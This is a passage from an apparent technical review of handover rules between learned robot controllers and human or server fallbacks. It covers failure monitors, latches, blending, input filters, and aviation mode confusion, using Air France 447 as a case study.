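| Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Band over the whole run | 72% | 16% |
| Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% |

Even the first two flagged more successful runs than the nominal rates allow, probably because the tests included altered objects and positions. The guarantee covers only runs that resemble the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes this condition as only approximately true for new tasks. When *SAFE* (2025) tested a monitor on tasks that were not in its calibration data, false alarms exceeded the nominal rate on three of five benchmarks.

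Varying thresholds also rely on runs following a similar timetable. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses constant thresholds because its episodes differ too much in length. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead accumulates evidence against a learned safety condition, and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole episode as long as that condition holds.

### VLA Handover

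Nishio (2026), in *VLA Handover*, applied a latch to two vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. A small model on the robot starts every task. If an alert is triggered, a larger, more reliable model on a server takes over and keeps control until the episode ends. The aim is to send the server few requests so that it can support more robots.

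The software checks for an alert every half second, using two scores from FIPER. The first measures novelty. One network with fixed random weights converts the small model's internal representation of the scene into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained on successful runs to reproduce that list. The distance between their outputs grows when the scene is unlike those in the successful runs.

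The second score measures uncertainty. The small model proposes 16 possible movement sequences for the same scene. For each future step, the software divides space into cells and computes the entropy of the 16 proposed hand positions:

−Σ q log₂ q,

where q is the share of positions in a cell. The result is 0 if all 16 positions share a cell, 1 if they split evenly between two cells, and 4 if each has its own. The score is the average over the sequence. Römer and colleagues prefer entropy to the spread of positions because a robot that could pick up either of two objects may propose movements that are far apart without being unsure how to make either one.

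The software adds up each score over recent checks, giving R(t) for novelty and A(t) for uncertainty. The handover happens the first time that

R(t) > θ_R(t) and A(t) > θ_A(t).

Either score can rise during a run that ends well, so requiring both to rise prevents many false alarms. The thresholds θ_R and θ_A are set from successful runs, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. Nishio tested the system on four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and chose constant thresholds for two groups and time-varying thresholds for the other two. In the Spatial group, which used a separate threshold for each moment, 24.8% of successful runs in the development data triggered an alert.

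Before the server model takes over, the arm opens its gripper and returns to its starting position, which can take four seconds. The table gives the results.

| Task group | Success, small model alone | Success, server model throughout | Success with handover | Server requests per episode, throughout | Server requests per episode, with handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 83.8% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 15.0 | 3.4 |
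| Goal | 76.3% | 94.0% | 91.0% | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| Spatial | 67.3% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 12.6 | 6.5 |
| Long | 35.0% | 93.2% | 63.6% | 29.2 | 19.2 |

In the Object group, the small model alone failed 81 of 500 episodes. The alert caught 76 of these, and the server model completed 53 of those 76. The alert also interrupted 28 episodes that the small model would have completed, and the server model completed all 28.

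The system needed extra time to achieve this. Nishio raised the time limit in the Object group from the benchmark's 280 steps to 500. At the original limit, handover succeeded in 82.4% of episodes, barely more than the small model's 82.0%. A landing approach also has a fixed end, but abandoning it and flying another would serve the same purpose as resetting the arm.

Unnecessary handovers caused failures even though the server model was better than the small model. When Nishio lowered the thresholds until about 90% of successful runs would trigger an alert, the server model took over 382 Object episodes that the small model would have completed, and failed 75 of them. Overall success fell to 82.8%, and the system made more requests than it would have with the server in control throughout.

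The evidence that the alerts came at a good moment is mixed. Handing over at a fixed time did 4 points worse than the alerts in the Goal group and 9 points worse in the Spatial group, but slightly better in the Long group, at 64.2%. In the Object group, a fixed handover at step 200 came within a point of the alerts with about the same number of requests, though Nishio added that setting after seeing the test results.

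Both parties are machines, so the experiment provides no evidence about human takeovers. The server model typically replied in a quarter of a second, and the simulation paused while the robot waited.

### Alerts that come too late

An accurate alert is of little use if it comes too late to save the task. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) recorded the state of simulated robots at regular intervals, then restarted failed runs from each recorded point to test whether the task was still recoverable. They counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate gave the restarted run at least a 50% chance of success.

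For one model, only 14 of 66 failed runs had any point from which the robot could still recover by carrying on. A scripted recovery movement raised this to 33. In those 33 runs, the last recoverable point typically came at step 64 of 220, but a monitor that watched for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. The deadline for a handover therefore depends on who or what takes over, and it would be earlier still for a pilot, who needs time to take control.

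Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether restarting a run whenever this monitor raised an alarm was worthwhile. They counted a restart as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. Stopping a failing run early saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 restarts, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 restarts. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from nearly 14 detected failures. Restarting would have been worthwhile only if the monitor had flagged fewer than 1% of successful runs, but it flagged 7.25%. Its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, and another monitor with the same nominal rate flagged 26.5%.

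The balance would differ for an aircraft, where a missed failure is far worse than lost time. But a designer still needs to know how common failures are before adding a latch. If the controller fails on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor flags 5% of good approaches, about 50 of every 51 handovers are unnecessary, even if the monitor catches every failure.

### Committing for one stage

Reinforcement learning has a formal version of stage-level commitment, called an *option*. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) defines an option as a set of states in which it can start, a policy that chooses actions while it is active, and a function giving the probability that it ends in each state. A higher-level policy picks an option and chooses again only when that option ends. On a landing approach, one option could be for the pilot to fly until the aircraft is back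 on the centreline and steady.

Software can learn options from experience, but the learned options often last only a step or two. In Harb and colleagues' tests on Atari games, the probability of ending an option at each step quickly rose to 100%. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the best possible behaviour doesn't require longer commitments, since a policy can choose again at every step. Learning can also produce the opposite result, where a single option runs for the entire task.

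They therefore added a *deliberation cost*, η, for ending an option. Let A be the value of continuing the current option minus the value of choosing again. Learning normally makes an option more likely to end wherever A is below zero, but with the deliberation cost it does so only where A is below −η. This gives the current option the same kind of margin that a switching cost gives whoever has control. Longer options also spread the deliberation cost over more steps. An option with a 90% chance of continuing at each step lasts ten steps on average, so its deliberation cost is about η/10 per step.

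In Amidar, a maze-like game, options learned with the cost ended mostly at intersections, where the player has a choice to make. In the version that counted only the immediate cost of ending an option, scores in all four games were highest at η = 0.02 and lower at 0.03. A second version, which also counted future costs, showed no such pattern, so the right cost is hard to predict.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) shows what happens when commitments become too long. The paper's software learned to find a goal in a simulated four-room building.

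| Cost of ending an option | Average length of an option | Average path to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 steps | 27 steps |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 steps | 30 steps |
| Higher for options that have just begun | 27 steps | 69 steps |
| Based on how much better the current option is | 3.0 steps | 19 steps |

The method with the longest commitments also produced by far the longest paths. In a second task, Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal after 250 episodes. Their method, in the last row, then succeeded in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based cost.

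But their method would be poor at preventing chatter. It sets the cost equal to the current option's lead over the best alternative, so the cost shrinks to zero when the two are equally good, which is exactly when a noisy comparison is most likely to flip back and forth. A handover rule would also need a minimum cost.

### Longer turns for human operators

Some robots already divide a task into stages with a person. *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which planning software moves a robot arm into position and a human does the delicate parts. To hang a tool on a frame, for instance, the human first inserts the frame into its stand. The software takes control back once it detects that the frame is attached. Because this handover depends on a completed goal, a fluctuating confidence score can't trigger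 it.

Fifteen people spent ten minutes on each of three tasks with this system, and the same time with a conventional one in which they controlled the robot throughout. On a coffee-making task, they completed 431 demonstrations with the shared system and 168 with the conventional one. They rated the shared system's mental demand at 36 out of 100, compared with 74 for the conventional one, and their frustration at 30, compared with 65. The study shows that controlling the robot for selected stages is easier than controlling it throughout, but it didn't include a system that could switch at every step. The designers had also decided in advance which stages to give the human, and a robot could wait in a queue until the operator was free.

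Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, make the choice once, before the episode begins. Their system estimates each controller's probability of success, p, from the starting situation. A human turn costs 1 and a failure costs 5, and the system assumes that the human always succeeds. The robot therefore acts alone when

p + ασ > 0.8,

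where σ is the uncertainty of the estimate and α sets how willing the system is to experiment.

In a test with a real wheeled robot that had to get through a partly closed door, this rule used 142 human turns over 400 episodes and had 60 failures, for a total cost of 442. Putting all 142 human turns at the start led to 75 failures and a total cost of 517. Each method was run once. In one of two simulated tasks, putting all the human turns first did about as well as this rule.

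Choosing the controller before the episode starts avoids a mid-task takeover, since the human is ready from the first step, but it can't respond to anything that goes wrong later. The formula also favours a controller whose abilities are uncertain, because the system learns by trying it. That is reasonable for a small robot at a door, but a landing system should subtract the uncertainty instead of adding it.

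### Who decides when control returns

A latch keeps the human in control even after the machine has recovered, which wastes the machine. If haze covers the runway for five seconds early in the approach, the pilot may have to fly for the remaining 50. The problem grows when one person looks after several robots. Suppose an operator supervises ten robots on ten-minute tasks, and two of them hand over halfway through. With a latch, those two need ten minutes of the operator's time in total, which leaves none for anything else. If each could take control back after a minute of help, the total would be two minutes.

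Some of that time would go to tasks that fail anyway. In Nishio's Long group, episodes that failed after a handover made up 36% of the total but used 63% of the server requests. An operator should therefore be able to abandon a hopeless task before time runs out.

The alternative is to let the machine resume control. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) calls in a stronger robot model only for the steps that a monitor flags. This rescued 10.1% of the episodes that the weaker model failed on its own, compared with 5.1% when the help came at random times. The stronger model was in control for 38% of steps. Nishio's latch rescued a much larger share on the same group of tasks, but Chen's weaker model failed 92% of episodes alone and Nishio's failed only 33%, so the two results don't show which approach is better.

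A latch can avoid much of the waste if the pilot may return control by a deliberate action, such as pressing a button. The latch then blocks only automatic returns, as some aircraft systems do. The controller could hand over again later, but each new cycle would require the pilot to return control again, so control could never alternate faster than the pilot chose. The pilot could also finish a correction before returning control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) suggests that robot operators could have a similar freedom to refuse a change of control in the middle of a manoeuvre.

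This relies on the pilot's judgement of the machine. Hoque and colleagues argue that people find it hard to tell when a robot needs help and when to give control back, and that watching for these moments is a burden. A pilot who is already flying doesn't have to watch for the moment to take over, but would need a display showing whether the controller's score has recovered and for how long.

A latch can also waste more in a longer episode. It wastes little on a one-minute approach, which has time for only one full handover anyway. On a three-hour motorway drive, a latch triggered by a patch of fog could leave the driver steering for hours, so committing only until the next junction would make more sense. A pilot or driver who loses consciousness can't press a button, so an automatic backup must still be able to override the latch.

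## Blending and input filtering as alternatives to a handover

Under all the rules so far, either the pilot or the controller has sole command of the aircraft at any moment. If both act at once, nobody has to take over. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses terms that date from 1978. Human and machine *trade* control when they do the same task at different times, and *share* it when they do it together. Blending shares control by combining their commands into one. Input filtering lets the human keep acting but blocks any input that fails a test.

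### A weighted sum of two commands

A blended command is

u = αu_M + (1 − α)u_H,

where u_M is the machine's command, u_H is the human's, and the weight α lies between 0 and 1. If the controller commands 3 degrees of rudder and the pilot commands 1 degree, an α of 0.5 gives 2 degrees. Authority is then divided between them. An ordinary handover is the special case in which α jumps from 1 to 0.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, apply this to remote operation of a robot arm. Suppose someone steers the arm towards a table with a cup and a bottle on it. The software estimates which object the person wants, computes its own movement towards that object, and mixes this with the joystick command. It can raise α as its confidence about the goal increases. Their user study indicated that α should depend on the robot's confidence in both itself and the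 user.

Confidence in the goal differs from the confidence score in the landing example. A robot may be very good at grasping cups and still be unable to infer whether the person wants one.

The probability of a goal can also be misleading. Suppose the person wants a spoon that isn't on the software's list. The movement fits neither the cup nor the bottle well, but it fits the cup nine times better, so the software gives the cup a probability of 90% and steers towards it. To avoid such mistakes, *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) bases the weight on a separate estimate of confidence in the most likely goal. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) limits α to 0.8 so the human always keeps some control.

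### A noisy weight and two safe routes

Suppose a car approaches a truck parked in the middle of the road. The driver steers 3 degrees to the right and the controller steers 3 degrees to the left. Either would miss the truck, and so would any angle greater than 2 degrees. Counting right as positive, the blended steering angle is

3(1 − α) − 3α = 3 − 6α degrees.

Suppose the weight α rises linearly from 0 at a confidence score of 0.75 to 1 at a score of 0.95, and the score has the same average (0.85) and standard deviation (0.05) as in the landing example. Then α averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the steering angle averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 degrees. If the noise is independent from one tenth of a second to the next, the angle typically changes by about 2 degrees in that time. There would be no handovers to log, but the noise would still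 move the wheels.

The disturbance equals the noise in the weight multiplied by the gap between the two commands. If both parties steered 3 degrees to the right, the noise would have no effect. If α rose from 0 to 1 over a score range of 0.01 instead of 0.20, the blend would behave almost like a single threshold.

Smoothing the weight reduces the noise. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages each new weight with the previous one, which would cut the typical change in the car's steering to less than 1 degree per step. But the car would still crash, because even a perfectly steady α leads to a collision if it is between 1/6 and 5/6. At 0.5, the car steers straight into the truck.

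Trautman (2015) points out in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Trautman proved that blending is generally not the best way to combine human and machine input when either party has more than one good option. The proposed alternative considers several safe routes and favours one close to what the human wants. In the example, the controller would also consider passing on the right and would go along with the driver. Trautman did not test the method in experiments.

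If a pilot and a controller are lining up with different runways, blending their inputs can send the aircraft towards the grass in between, just as rapid switching can. Blending also doesn't guarantee stability. With the stiff and soft controllers described earlier, the swings die away if α is constant, but they could still grow if α rose and fell smoothly in time with them.

### Accepting or rejecting each input

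Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction*, used input filtering to teach a difficult movement. Participants sat with their left arm strapped to a powerful robot. Moving the arm from side to side moved an on-screen cart with a pendulum hanging from it. In each 30-second attempt, participants tried to swing the pendulum up and balance it upright.

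The software accepted or rejected the participant's push sixty times a second. The robot moved freely with accepted pushes. It cancelled rejected ones with an equal and opposite force, so the cart continued at the same speed. The software never substituted a better push, so participants could still fail.

The first study had 28 participants, who each made 90 attempts in one day. Eighteen had the filter on for the middle 30 attempts, while the other ten practised without help throughout. The filter allowed any push that could still be corrected within a second. Once it was off again, the filter group had improved more than the control group on three of four measures, including how quickly they got the pendulum upright, but not on how long they kept it balanced.

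The second study used a stricter filter, which accepted a push only if it roughly matched the direction an optimal controller would choose. Participants attended two sessions about a week apart. Twenty used the filter in the first session, 20 used it in the second, and 13 never used it. Among the 40 who used it, 79% of attempts succeeded with the filter and 35% without it.

The lasting benefit was much smaller. A week after training, the first group had an average error of 0.621 without the filter, compared with 0.629 for the control group. Their pendulums also spent more time near the upright position, but didn't reach it sooner or stay balanced for longer. By the end of the session, the control group had caught up. The difference in error was barely significant (p = 0.0499), and that test treated each person's 30 attempts as independent. An analysis that accounted for repeated attempts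 found no overall difference between the groups on any measure.

Fitzsimons and colleagues' abstract gives a total of 68 participants, but the groups add up to 81, a difference equal to the 13 people in the second study's control group. The studies provide strong evidence that the filter helped while it was on and weaker evidence that it improved learning. They compared the filter only with unassisted practice, so they don't show whether it works better than handing control to the machine for longer turns.

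### Fast switching without a takeover

The pendulum participants coped with 60 decisions a second because they kept watching the pendulum and moving their arm throughout, so an accepted push took effect at once. In Hoque and colleagues' formula for the operator's burden, the latency L of each switch would be close to zero, so even a very large number of switches would add little to that burden.

Whether rapid switching counts as chatter therefore depends on what each switch requires of the human. If the pilot is already flying and can carry on through the switch, a turn in control may need to last only a sixtieth of a second, rather than the several seconds needed after a takeover.

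A filter also needs a safe outcome when it blocks an input. A cart on a screen can coast for a moment, but an aircraft still needs someone to fly it if the filter keeps rejecting the pilot's commands. The test for rejecting inputs has to be reliable too. Deferral is meant for situations when the machine's judgement is doubtful, so a filter that relies on the same judgement could block the correction the machine needs. For example, a controller that has not detected a truck on the runway might reject the pilot's attempt to climb away.

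*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) describes a gentler filter that adjusts the driver's inputs instead of rejecting them. It makes the smallest change to the steering and pedal inputs that stops the safety margin from shrinking too fast. For example, it might require the car to keep at least 90% of its current margin at each step. With 10 metres to spare, the car could use up 1 metre in the next step, but with 2 metres it could use only 0.2. The paper compares this filter with a "last-resort" filter, which leaves the driver alone until the last moment at which the car can still avoid leaving the track or hitting another car, then takes over completely. The gentler filter's corrections begin earlier and build up gradually.

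In a study of 83 people in a racing simulator, drivers reported feeling more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied with the gradual filter than with the last-resort one. The gradual filter also prevented failures at least as well. The study supports gradual correction over sudden overrides, provided the software can measure danger well.

### Blending compared with taking over

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared blending with a full takeover. Fourteen people used a gamepad to help a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, and 13 of them also worked with a real arm. The model had full control whenever the person gave no input. When the person moved the controls, one of three methods applied:

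- Takeover gave the person full control of the arm's movement.
- The fixed blend gave each party a weight of 0.5.
- The agreement-based blend set α = 1/(1 + e^(−6c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. The model's weight was close to 1 when the commands agreed, 0.5 when they were at right angles, and close to 0 when they were opposed.

The workload scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

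| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Human alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Fixed blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blend | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

In simulation, the fixed blend was no better than the human alone. One task required people to push steadily against the model, and opposite commands cancel out when weighted equally. The agreement-based blend avoids this by yielding to the person, but, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the arm can still hit an obstacle. If the model steers diagonally left and the person diagonally right, the commands are at right angles and the arm goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues ran no pairwise significance tests among the three methods, so the ranking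 is tentative.

Smith and colleagues compared blending with takeover as ways for people to correct a robot while it was learning. The blending weight depends on how closely the person's and robot's commands agree, how familiar the situation is to the robot, and how hard the person pushes. Blending reduced the jump in the command at the start and end of each correction by 57%. In a study with 14 novices, it also reduced task completion time and the number of steps spent correcting. However, the novices' ratings suggested that the two methods felt equally smooth, and the workload results were inconclusive.

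Blending can also delay a correction. On a simulated coffee-making task, Smith and colleagues measured how long the robot took to come within 20% of the person's commanded direction and speed. The median was 0.15 seconds with takeover and 0.20 seconds with their adaptive blend. With a fixed blend of equal weights it was 1.15 seconds, in which time the landing aircraft would travel 80 metres.

In *Sharing but Not Caring*, Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) studied a form of shared control that avoids averaging. Participants wore a headset and guided a simulated robot through a forest, with a one-second delay on their controls. They could shift the robot's preferred path by up to 5 metres to either side, and the planner then looked for a collision-free route near the shifted path. The alternative was to switch to manual steering whenever they wanted.

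In two studies with 20 participants each, Kalliokoski and colleagues found no significant difference in workload or completion time between sharing control and switching it. Average workload was 48.5 with sharing and 50.9 with switching in the first study, and 50.6 and 50.3 in the second. Of the 40 participants, 21 preferred switching. Most of the statistical results favoured no real difference. In an earlier version, the robot overrode people as soon as they stopped steering, which participants described as "fighting against the robot".

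In all three comparisons, people were already watching the robot and decided for themselves when to intervene. None of the studies included a machine that handed over control whenever a noisy score fell below a threshold. The studies show that blending can work about as well as a takeover, and sometimes better, but they don't show how much it would reduce chatter.

### Constant attention and unclear responsibility

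Blending suits a pilot who would have both hands on the controls anyway. The pilot stays involved throughout the approach, so never has to take over after a period of inactivity. But deferral is often meant to free the human for other work. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* argues that blending requires human input at every step, which makes it tiring over long periods and impractical for several tasks at once. Zhou and colleagues' methods partly avoid this by letting the model act alone when the person is idle. Even so, people were active for 32% to 47% of the time on average and had to watch for the rest, which an operator could not do for ten robots at once.

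Some people also prefer full control. In Zhou and colleagues' real-arm tasks, one experienced robot user with quadriplegia was about 15% faster and just as successful with shared control as without it, but ranked unassisted control first. The user's workload score was higher with assistance (36.7 to 44.2) than without it (27.5).

Blending also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a movement. If the car hits the parked truck, the driver's command and the controller's command may each have been safe on its own. Investigators would need a record of both commands and the weight at every step, and might still find that neither command alone determined the car's path. Drivers also have trouble telling who is responsible for a movement as it happens, because the car does not go where the steering wheel is pointing.

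De Winter and colleagues discuss *haptic shared control*, in which the machine applies a force to the steering wheel instead of altering the driver's command afterwards. The steering wheel and the car's front wheels stay connected, and the driver can at least feel which way the machine is steering and push back. The researchers found only a few experiments that directly compared sharing control with trading it. After debating the choice for driving, they concluded that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones.

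## Mode confusion in aviation and what it implies for deferral

Blending can leave a driver unsure which party caused a movement. Trading control should avoid this, because only one party has authority at a time, but the pilot still has to know which one. *Mode confusion* is a human's mistaken belief about which automation mode is active or what it will do. Aviation has decades of experience with it, but mostly with autopilots that have many modes and change them occasionally, rather than controllers that hand over many times a minute.

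### What pilots reported

In the early 1990s, two human-factors researchers at Ohio State University studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can steer the aircraft along a programmed route. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of those, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they didn't understand. Among respondents with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79% agreed that the automation still surprised them.

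The pilots also described incidents, and in 28 of these reports the automation had changed mode without a command from the pilot. Most often, the pilot had selected a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. If that rate takes the airspeed out of its target range, the automation switches to another mode, and the rate can change dramatically. The cockpit displays the new mode, but pilots still found such changes hard to follow.

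Pilots can also know which mode is active and still be wrong about what it will do. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000, and they didn't enter the new altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent starting, the aircraft stayed level. The airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots by the time they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to catch up with its planned path.

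Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the survey shows what kinds of confusion occur but not how common they are. The researchers then had 20 experienced pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They included difficult situations and asked the pilots at quiet moments what the automation would do next. The pilots handled standard tasks well but had gaps in their understanding that could matter in unusual, urgent situations.

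Aviation Week's *Understanding Mode Consequences* reports that in 2013 a working group still found pilots who did not know what selecting certain modes could lead to.

### Finding mode confusion before a flight

Engineers can check a design for possible mode confusion before anyone flies it. They describe the automation as a *state machine*, which lists the automation's modes and the events that switch it between them. They then write a simpler state machine for the pilot's mental model, containing only what the pilot has learned and can see on the displays.

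A computer starts both machines in the same mode, applies every possible sequence of events, and records each pair of modes they reach. If the modes in a pair differ, the pilot could become confused through the sequence of events that produced that pair.

The 737's automation leaves rate-of-climb mode when the pilot selects another mode or when the airspeed gets too low. A pilot might know only about the first condition, in which case low airspeed changes the automation's mode while the pilot's mental model stays in the old one.

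Another check is whether the same display and the same event can lead to different results. Suppose a car's cruise control displays only the word "on" but stores the last speed the driver set. Pressing "resume" could take the car to 60 km/h or to 110, and the driver can't tell which from the display. The designer has to display the stored speed or remove the memory.

These checks find possible confusions without showing how likely they are, and their results depend on the mental model the engineers assume. Flying hours may be a poor guide to that model. In a later experiment, pilots' performance in difficult scenarios was related to how they thought the automation worked, but not to their flight experience.

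### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at night and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, gives a detailed account. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and one of the two copilots announced that he had the controls. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

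According to a simulation by BEA, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left if the copilot flying it had done nothing, but its altitude would hardly have changed. Instead, the copilot repeatedly pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled.

Besides the autopilot, the rules governing the flight controls also changed. The A330's computers use these rules, which Airbus calls *control laws*, to convert the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack so that the pilot can't stall the aircraft. When the speed readings failed, the computers switched to alternate law, which removes that protection and gives the pilot only a stall warning.

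The computers normally use the middle of three speed readings. If it falls by more than 30 knots in one second, they switch to alternate law immediately. According to BEA's first interim report, they then compare the speed at the start and end of a short window, and the result comes about ten seconds after the switch. If the two speeds differ by less than 50 knots, normal law returns; otherwise, alternate law stays in force.

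This check comes after the switch to the more cautious setting, whereas an ordinary confirmation delay comes before it. The system therefore responds to a lasting fault without delay, although a brief fault removes some protections for a few seconds.

On flight 447, two of the three speed measurements were valid again after 41 seconds, but alternate law stayed in force until the end. Valid speeds therefore no longer meant that the aircraft had its usual protection against a stall.

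The cockpit displayed the change to alternate law by replacing green marks with amber crosses on the attitude display and showing a message that included the words "PROT LOST". But alternate law has several levels, and BEA notes that the message didn't distinguish between them or specify which protections remained. The other copilot read out the change only after the stall warning first sounded. A pilot who thought the aircraft was still in normal law could have dismissed that warning as irrelevant. This would be a clear case of mode confusion, but investigators can't establish what the pilots believed.

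### Guidance that came and went

The *flight director* displays two green bars that the pilot keeps centred to follow its steering guidance. On the A330, the computers remove the bars when fewer than two sets of air data are valid. The bars return automatically once the data have been valid for about a second, even if the mode has changed in the meantime.

The table shows when the bars came back during flight 447, in time since the autopilot disconnected. They had first disappeared three seconds after it disconnected.

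| Bars reappeared after | Stayed visible for | What the vertical guidance aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 4 seconds | Returning to the cruise altitude |
| 21 seconds | 10 seconds | Climbing at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 37 seconds | 1 second | Climbing at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 42 seconds | 53 seconds | Climbing at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 167 seconds | 6 seconds | Climbing at 1,400 feet a minute |
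| 232 seconds | 1 second | Not recorded |

The bars appeared or disappeared eight times in 39 seconds. The one-second confirmation delay was too short to prevent this.

Before the fault, the bars guided the pilot to hold the cruise altitude. When they returned for the second time, they guided the pilot to climb. Only a small line of text at the top of the display showed this change, and neither copilot ever read the new mode aloud. Four seconds after the bars returned for the fourth time, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The bars were then indicating a slightly higher nose, when the pilot needed to lower it.

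BEA concludes that this behaviour probably played a role in the accident. Bars that vanish when the data are bad seem more trustworthy when they return, because their presence implies the data are good again. They are also bright and in the middle of the display. But BEA isn't certain that the pilots noticed the bars come and go, or that the pilot flying followed them during the stall.

BEA's second interim report examined 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings. In most of them, the bars disappeared and returned, but every aircraft stayed within its safe flying limits. Flickering guidance is therefore not enough on its own to cause an accident, though it may have made this one more likely.

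The stall warning also stopped and started. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack measurements as invalid and silenced the warning. The aircraft was falling so steeply that its measured speed repeatedly dropped below this limit. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

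The alarm therefore sounded after the correct action and stopped after the wrong one. Silence could mean that the aircraft wasn't stalled or that the computers had rejected the measurements. The warning restarted ten times after the first 100 seconds. The BEA thinks this made the situation much harder for the captain to understand when he returned to the cockpit, though by then it was probably too late to recover.

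The autopilot handed over once and did not re-engage itself, so there was no chatter in authority. The pilots had control for the rest of the flight, while the guidance and warnings kept changing.

### Two sensors that agree and are both wrong

The logic that brought back the bars had another weakness. It treated agreement between two speed readings as evidence that both were right.

BEA gives the example of an A330 whose indicated speed could fall from 272 knots to 97 if ice blocked a probe. If two blocked probes read 97 and 102 knots and a clear one reads the correct 272, the middle reading is 102, and the correct reading looks like the faulty one.

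Comparing sensors works well when they fail independently. If each of three probes failed independently on one flight in 10,000, two would fail together on about three flights in 100 million. But ice can affect all three at once, so the chance of a double failure depends mainly on how often aircraft meet such ice.

Angle-of-attack sensors can fail in the same way. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a flight near Perpignan, France, on which water left inside two of these sensors froze and locked them at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, so their readings stayed close together whatever the aircraft did. On Qantas flight 72, by contrast, only one sensor unit was faulty.

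EASA (2010) issued a directive on 22 December to address a weakness shared by the A330 and the related A340. If two airspeed readings became similar while both were still wrong, the computers would display the flight director bars again and let the pilots re-engage the autopilot, which might then pitch the aircraft abruptly.

The American version, published in the Federal Register (2011), set out the new procedure. After the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law, pilots were not to re-engage either system or follow the bars, even if the bars had returned. They first had to compare all the speed indications. They could use the automation again only after at least two sources had given a reliable speed for 30 seconds and the aircraft was stable on its intended path.

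In the 13 earlier cases, invalid readings had lasted as long as three minutes and 20 seconds without a break. Readings from two blocked probes could therefore match for 30 seconds and still be wrong. Waiting helps only if the pilots also compare the speeds with something ice doesn't affect, such as the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust.

This procedure was demanding for pilots already dealing with a confusing failure. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2015-0124R3* (2017) describes how regulators moved the protection into software. Airbus developed new flight control computer software that prevents pilots from engaging the autopilot when the airspeed is unreliable, and EASA mandated it through further directives. The US Department of Transportation summarises a similar American rule, which required operators to modify or replace all three primary flight control computers. Once an aircraft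 had the later software that the 2015 directive required, its operator could remove the 2010 procedure from the flight manual.

A learned controller could have the same weakness. If the training data for ThriftyDAgger's five networks included no trucks on runways, all five might treat a blocked runway as clear. A longer timer or a wider hysteresis band would not help, because the score would be steady but wrong.

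### Would chatter cause mode confusion?

The experience with autopilots suggests an argument against learned controllers that chatter:

1. A noisy confidence score with a single threshold changes authority many times a minute.
2. The pilot commands none of these changes.
3. Pilots often miss mode changes that they did not command.
4. A pilot who misses a change of authority will be wrong about who is flying.
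5. A pilot who is wrong about this may do nothing when the aircraft needs a correction, or move controls that have no effect.

The claim about switching has good mathematical support. The landing example produced 16 to 160 switches a minute with a single threshold, and the cloth-folding trials showed a similar problem on a real robot. The pilot commands none of the changes because the machine is designed to decide when to defer and when to take control back.

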